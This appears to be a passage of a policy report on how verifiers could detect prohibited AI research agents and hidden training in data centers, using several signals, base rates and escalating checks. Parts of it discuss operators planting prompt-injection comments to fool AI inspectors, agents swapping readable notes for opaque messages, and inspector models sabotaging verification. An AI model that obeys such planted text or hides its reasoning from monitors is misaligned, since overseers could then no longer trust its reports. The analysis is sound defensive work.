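Someone also has to plan the project and combine the pieces. If an agent does this, its conversation contains the whole plan and would be easy to recognize, but it might be hard to find. If the project used 1% of the company's tokens and the coordinating agent used 1% of the project's, the agent would account for 0.01% of the total. With the same classifier, the inspector would need about 37,000 samples weighted by tokens to have a 95% chance of detecting it. A careful operator could avoid that risk by leaving the planning to a few people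 or to an agent on undeclared chips.

### Inspectors that can be fooled

No human team could read 37,000 long sessions, so AI systems would have to do most of the inspecting. Cankaya describes two early examples. Hausenloy and Li built an inspector from Claude that reads a recording and returns a verdict, a confidence level and its reasons. In their demonstration, it used chip readings to judge whether the chip was training and how large the model was, but it didn't judge what the work was for. In a scheme called Agentic Witnessing, an AI auditor reads private files but can return only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". This limits how much the auditor can reveal about the files but doesn't make its answers more accurate.

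An AI inspector has to read text that the operator wrote, and the operator could plant instructions in it, for example in a code comment that tells any AI reader to classify the session as routine maintenance. The paper on Agentic Witnessing names this technique, known as prompt injection, as a threat. It takes almost no computing time, and the operator could test the wording on a copy of the inspector beforehand. A failed attempt would be risky, though, because the planted text would stay in the record and be much harder to explain than an ambiguous experiment.

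The three sets of computers in Cankaya's sealed room protect against tampered hardware, but not against a prompt that fools the AI inspector. They have to give identical answers, so they would most likely run the same inspection program, and a prompt that fooled one would fool all three. The parties could use several different AI inspectors and look into any disagreement, though this would cause more false alarms.

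States would also have to agree on which models to use as inspectors. A state might suspect a rival's model of ignoring certain violations, or of inventing them. Scher, writing about AI review of companies' code, adds that the reviewing systems must not be trying to sabotage the verification. An AI inspector might be closely related to the AI research agents it checks.

Reading the text works only if it reflects what the agents are doing. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic notes that AI systems may increasingly exchange messages that people and simple classifiers cannot follow. One of Cankaya's example rules for an agreement would require AI systems to keep their reasoning readable. Without such a rule, an operator could replace its agents' written notes with strings of numbers, and the sealed room would show that the model had produced them but not what they meant.

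## Combining the signals and deciding whether to raise an alarm

An agent's text is the best evidence of what it is working on, but a verifier can read only a small sample, and the operator can make the text misleading. The verifier would also need signals that are easier to collect. The table shows which of the five questions each signal helps to answer: whether a chip is doing AI computing, whether it is training or running inference, whether the work is an agent's, whether the agent is doing AI research, and who the research is for.

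| Signal | Question | Tested or argued? | Who could falsify it | Cost of falsifying or evading it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counters | AI computing? Training? | Tested on up to eight chips | Operator | Almost nothing to forge readings; up to an eightfold slowdown to disguise training |
| Power at the chip | AI computing? Training? | Tested on one chip | Operator, by changing the work or tampering with the probe | 28–69% of training speed |
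| Power at the building | Large training run? | Tested in simulation | Operator, by storing energy | About $350 of parts per kilowatt |
| Network traffic | Training across nodes? | Tested on four chips | Operator, if its own software does the monitoring | Little for small experiments; an estimated 13-fold slowdown for very large runs |
| Request patterns | Agent? | Differences measured, no classifier tested | Operator | Almost nothing if customers may run agents |
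| Scheduler and account records | AI research? For whom? | Argued | Operator | Little computing time, but the false records must agree |
| Customers' and banks' records | For whom? | Argued | Colluding customers or their government | Taxes, fees and the risk that someone talks |
| Sampled text | AI research? | Tested for broad topics only | Operator, by splitting or disguising the work | Not measured |

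In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-center computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. They argue that all verification tools are imperfect and that states often need to combine tools to make up for the weaknesses of each. Such a combination helps only if the tools fail for different reasons.

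### Signals that fail together

Chip counters, request logs, scheduler entries and account records all reach the verifier through the operator's software. A dishonest operator can forge all of them and make them agree, so four matching records are hardly better evidence than one.

Power probes, external network taps and customers' own records can also fail, but for separate reasons. Forging the counters does not change the current in a power cable, and a colluding customer cannot alter a network tap.

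Rahman and Tajdari found some evidence that a second instrument helps. On a desktop computer, they compared the power the chip reported with the power drawn at the wall socket during 49 workloads. The rest of the computer drew 68–80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180–230 watts during four kinds of disguised training, because the disguises kept the main processor busy. The chip's counters could not register this extra power. The difference would probably be harder to spot in a data center, where customers' work also keeps the main processors busy.

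Instruments whose readings are hard to forge at the same time may still raise the same false alarms. Prefill triggered one version of Gargiulo and Kulp's power detector in Kimpson's test, and it could trigger the counters too. A second flag from a similar instrument may therefore add little evidence, and the verifier would learn more from network traffic or the text of the prompts.

Comparing a data center's token count with its external traffic might reveal more than either signal alone. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes collecting raw evidence with taps on the link between a data center and the outside world, and leaves judging compliance to later analysis. Customers' prompts and answers usually have to cross this link, but a research agent's traffic doesn't have to if its software, model server and experiments are in the same building.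 A verifier with a trustworthy token count could compare it with the text that crossed the link and ask about any difference. But the operator could run the agent software from an office elsewhere, so that its requests arrived from outside like a customer's.

Scher and Thiergart describe a broader method called compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier checks it, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. It is hard to know how many chip-hours a declared job should take, because the share of a chip's capacity in use can vary from below 1% to around 90%, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Even a 5% margin of error would leave room for 5,000 unaccounted-for chips in a facility of 100,000. If research were declared as customer service, its chip-hours would be accounted for, so the total would not reveal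 it.

### A facility with 100,000 chips

Suppose an agreement reserves a facility with 100,000 chips for inference, but 1,000 of them run unauthorized training experiments. The verifier checks every chip once with Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, which catches 98.9% of training and wrongly flags 3.06% of other work. The classifier correctly flags 989 chips and wrongly flags about 3,029 of the other 99,000, so only about a quarter of the flagged chips are running training.

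The same classifier gives very different results when the amount of cheating changes:

| Chips running unauthorized training | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,890 | 2,754 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 989 | 3,029 | 25% |
| 100 | 99 | 3,057 | 3% |
| 10 | 10 | 3,060 | 0.3% |

In Rahman and Tajdari's own data, 97.4% of flags were correct, largely because 867 of the 1,404 runs were training. The classifier's probability scores need the same adjustment for how common training is. A score of 90%, calculated as if training and other work were equally common, means odds of nine to one. If only one chip in 100 is training, the odds fall to nine to 99, a probability of about 8%.

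Disguises make the result worse. Gargiulo and Kulp report that the classifier averages 98.2% accuracy on unfamiliar disguises, but Rahman and Tajdari report 92.2% for the same test. At 92.2%, the verifier would catch 922 of the 1,000 chips. If all 1,000 used the disguise that was hardest to detect, it would catch 426, and only about one flag in eight would be correct.

The verifier could check each chip over ten consecutive 30-second windows and flag it only if at least five of them look like training. If errors were independent across windows, a permitted chip would have about a 6 in a million chance of a false flag. The verifier could then expect fewer than one false flag in the whole facility and would still catch practically all the undisguised training.

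Errors are unlikely to be independent, though. A chip that processes long prompts in large batches may look like a training chip in every window. If all the false flags came from such jobs, the same 3,029 chips would fail the check every time. If a third of the false flags did, repeating the check would leave about 1,000 correct flags and 1,000 false ones.

Rahman and Tajdari's results suggest that many errors do recur. They tried windows from five seconds to two minutes long, and accuracy stayed between about 98% and 99%, although the longest windows contained 24 times as much data as the shortest. Independent errors should have become much rarer with that much more data, though lengthening a window is not quite the same as repeating a measurement.

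If a job repeatedly triggers false alarms, an inspector can investigate it once and ignore its later alarms, but the operator could then hide training in that job. Missed training can also recur, because a disguise that works in one window may well work in many later ones.

### Why the sum is impossible for research agents

None of these figures apply to a research agent's reasoning, which is inference. To repeat the calculation for these agents, a verifier would need to know how often a detector recognizes research agents and how often it wrongly flags customer agents. Nobody has measured either rate. The verifier would also have to count sessions or accounts instead of chips, because one chip serves many agents at once.

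A verifier can calculate how accurate the detector would need to be. Suppose a facility handles 61,000 agent sessions in a day, of which 1,000 are prohibited research and the rest are customer sessions. A detector that guessed at random would be right about once in 61 flags. If the detector recognizes 80% of the research sessions, it flags 800 correctly. For at least half of all flags to be right, it can wrongly flag no more than 800 of the 60,000 customer sessions, or 1.3%. With only 100 research sessions, the limit falls to about 0.13%.

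These limits also depend on how the agreement defines research. If customers may do AI research, a flag on a university's agent is a false alarm even though the detector correctly identified the work as AI research.

### From cheap screening to intrusive checks

A verifier can tolerate many false flags if each one leads only to a question. It needs much stronger evidence before it reads confidential text or shuts down chips. If missing a violation would do 19 times as much harm as asking an unnecessary question, the verifier should ask whenever the chance of a violation exceeds 5%. If a false accusation would do 19 times as much harm as a missed violation, the verifier should be at least 95% sure before making one.

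A sequence of checks might look like this:

| Step | What the verifier does | Evidence needed to start |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Checks all chip readings, request logs and job records | None |
| Clarification | Asks the operator to explain a job | A chance of a few percent |
| Outside comparison | Uses power probes, network taps or customers' records | An explanation that is missing or doubtful |
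| Content check | Has software examine selected text in a sealed environment | A discrepancy that cheaper checks cannot resolve, or random selection |
| Investigation | Interviews staff and asks for wider access to code and records | Suspicious content, or several independent discrepancies |
| Pause or accusation | Demands that chips stop, or reports a violation | Strong evidence from sources that fail separately |

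The order broadly follows the options in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which run from requests for clarification through focused investigations and more intrusive checks to emergency pauses and partial penalties. For clarification, the paper cites the permanent commissions that some arms-control agreements set up to settle ambiguities promptly. For focused investigations, it cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, which takes a fresh inventory of a facility's nuclear material when some findings are unclear. These inventories are slow and expensive, and the expense gives operators a reason to keep good records.

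In the facility with 100,000 chips, screening left 989 correct flags and 3,029 false ones. Suppose clarification and outside comparison together clear 90% of the false flags but also 5% of the correct ones. That leaves 940 correct flags and 303 false ones. If the content check then clears the same percentages, 893 correct flags and 30 false ones remain, so about 97% of flags are correct. Screening and the later checks have together missed 107 of the 1,000 chips. This hardly matters if investigating one chip leads to the others, but a project with only a few chips might go undetected.

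These clearance rates are invented, and they assume that each step corrects mistakes the previous one made. They also apply only to training. A research agent whose experiments run elsewhere would probably never trigger the screening, however low the threshold. The verifier should therefore sample some text at random, in proportion to token use, even where nothing looks suspicious.

### Fault or violation?

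When a replay gives a different answer from the original, the cause may be an undeclared model or just a wrongly recorded software setting. The attribution problem is to find out which, and a dishonest operator would always say it was a recording error.

Known fault rates help rule out some excuses for a mismatch. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites two studies of memory errors, one that found up to one error per billion device-hours and another that found up to 30. If each chip counts as one device, a facility with 100,000 chips would have at most one error every 14 months at the lower rate and one every two weeks at the higher rate. A verifier that replayed only a tiny share of requests would almost never encounter one, so an operator could not plausibly blame random memory errors for a mismatch every week.

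Software faults are harder to predict, so the parties would need trials to find out how often they occur. Suppose trials with honest operators produce one unexplained mismatch per 10,000 replays, and the verifier replays 10,000 requests a month. An honest operator would then have three or more mismatches in about 8% of months. A cheater who caused two extra mismatches a month could therefore blame chance for a while. After a year, though, the verifier would have about 36 mismatches where it expected 12, and the probability of an honest operator producing that many is less than one in ten million.

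Such a count would show that something was wrong, but not that anyone had cheated. One faulty update could cause dozens of related mismatches. An operator could also run unreliable equipment during the trials, so that a high rate of mismatches would look normal later.

The agreement can make some of these disputes easier to settle by requiring the operator to keep certain records and answer questions by a deadline. The verifier could then penalize missing records without proving what they would have shown. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that in nuclear non-proliferation, parties can presume that a refusal to cooperate indicates a violation.

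The verifier may also need to know whether to blame a tenant, the operator or a government. The same work suggests requiring cloud providers and governments to report violations they discover. They should usually notice a violation before an international inspector does, so failing to report one might indicate that they were involved. Failing to report research agents is weaker evidence of involvement, because an honest provider might not recognize them either.

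### When the risk of detection deters

In cryptography, a covert adversary is a party that cheats only when it expects to avoid detection. If cheating would be worth $1 billion to an operator and getting caught would cost it $10 billion, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught exceeds 10%. Because a covert cheater has to escape every check, a 1% chance of detection each day would add up to more than 10% by the 11th day and 97% after a year.

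As with sampled text, these daily chances add up only if the same disguise does not work every time, so the verifier would have to keep changing its methods.

The argument also depends on investigations being able to prove violations. Suppose the verifier can investigate 100 chips a day, chosen at random from those that screening has flagged. If 1,000 chips were running unauthorized training, about 25 of those investigations would involve a real violation, and the verifier would almost certainly discover the cheating on the first day. With ten such chips, the chance of discovering it that day would be about 28%. If investigating a real violation produced proof only one time in 20, that chance would fall to about 1.6%. Investigations of research agents could easily be this inconclusive.

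Frequent false alarms also make it easier for an operator to explain away a real one. An operator could cause more false alarms by running more permitted jobs that resemble training, and it would lose little by doing so if it needed those jobs done anyway. But treating every anomaly as cheating would be dangerous. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because of intelligence about weapons that turned out not to exist.

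*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests reduced penalties, or penalties applied only some of the time, when evidence is ambiguous. Such penalties would discourage an operator from committing a serious violation through many ambiguous incidents, but they would also sometimes punish honest operators for faults, which could make states less willing to join.

According to the same work, a cheater will look for the weakest part of a verification system, so the system's overall chance of detecting cheating is roughly the chance at that part. Adding a fifth instrument to a declared data center therefore does little to deter an operator that can run its research on undeclared chips.

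### A test with real traffic

Measuring whether a detector can find research agents would require an AI company's cooperation. The test would need request logs from research and customer agents on the same model, as well as readings from every other signal, with ordinary chat, batch jobs and rollouts running alongside. With the customers' consent, independent reviewers would label the sessions using the agreement's definition of research. The detector would again need to be trained on some companies and tested on others. Some rounds should contain no prohibited research, so that inspectors could not assume there was something to find.

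A red team, a group that tries to defeat the detector, would then have a complete copy of it and time to practice, because Rahman and Tajdari's classifier performed worst against white-box evasion. The test should also measure how much useful research the red team completes, because a disguise that halves the team's output is much less attractive than one that doesn't reduce it.

The results should include detection and false-positive rates at several thresholds, and show whether errors recur for the same customers and whether different signals fail on the same sessions. If the detector flagged none of 3,000 randomly chosen customers, testers could be 95% confident that it would wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of customers. Testing 3,000 sessions from ten customers would be much less informative. Estimating a detection rate of around 80% to within five percentage points would require testing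 the detector on about 250 separate research projects.

IFP proposes two kinds of competition that would cover parts of this problem. The smaller prizes, such as the one for classifying workloads from telemetry, would only require entrants to identify the broad type of work (pre-training, inference or reinforcement learning, for example), so a winning entry might be unable to tell a research agent from a customer agent. IFP says early evidence suggests that identifying the broad type may be trivial when nobody is hiding anything, so the prizes should focus on resistance to tampering.

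IFP's larger competition, an "adversarial grand challenge", is closer to what is needed. Companies or national AI institutes would each receive a small cluster, run real AI workloads on it and make mock agreements with one another. They could win prizes for breaking an agreement without getting caught, or for proving that another team had broken one. One sample rule allows only inference, and another bans inference on certain virology topics. A third would allow reinforcement learning only if it aims to make a model better aligned with human intentions. Like a rule on research agents, this third rule depends on the purpose of the work, and IFP says it may be impossible in principle to verify.

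Each cluster would use less than about a megawatt, which is enough for about 700 chips if each chip and its share of the servers and cooling take 1.4 kilowatts. Such a cluster could show which disguises work, but it would lack the large customer base needed to measure false alarms. IFP also proposes a pilot data center, which could be a better place for the full test if it served real customers. IFP wants intelligence agencies to try to defeat the pilot's safeguards, because a contest could not match what a determined state might do. It adds that red teams probably would not reveal some weaknesses, such as an employee open to blackmail, and that experts should look for these on paper.

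*Verifying International Agreements on AI* also proposes starting with pilot projects, then red teaming, before widespread adoption. It describes six layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each layer is meant to verify compliance on its own. Workload classification is only a supplement, because its results are too coarse to enforce rules against particular kinds of development or deployment. Testers could check how independent the layers are by removing one at a time and seeing whether the rest still detect the red team.

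The scheme covers work that uses thousands of chips for several months, so it might not catch the 1,000 chips in the example or a small group of research agents. Its three layers that rely on people would also weaken as AI research needs fewer people. Public lists name 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, any of whom might have reported a violation. The paper suggests that developers could be required to train research agents to refuse prohibited work and report it. People could remove this training, but they would then be potential whistleblowers. A red team could test how many people it takes to remove the training, and whether the agents still do useful research afterwards.
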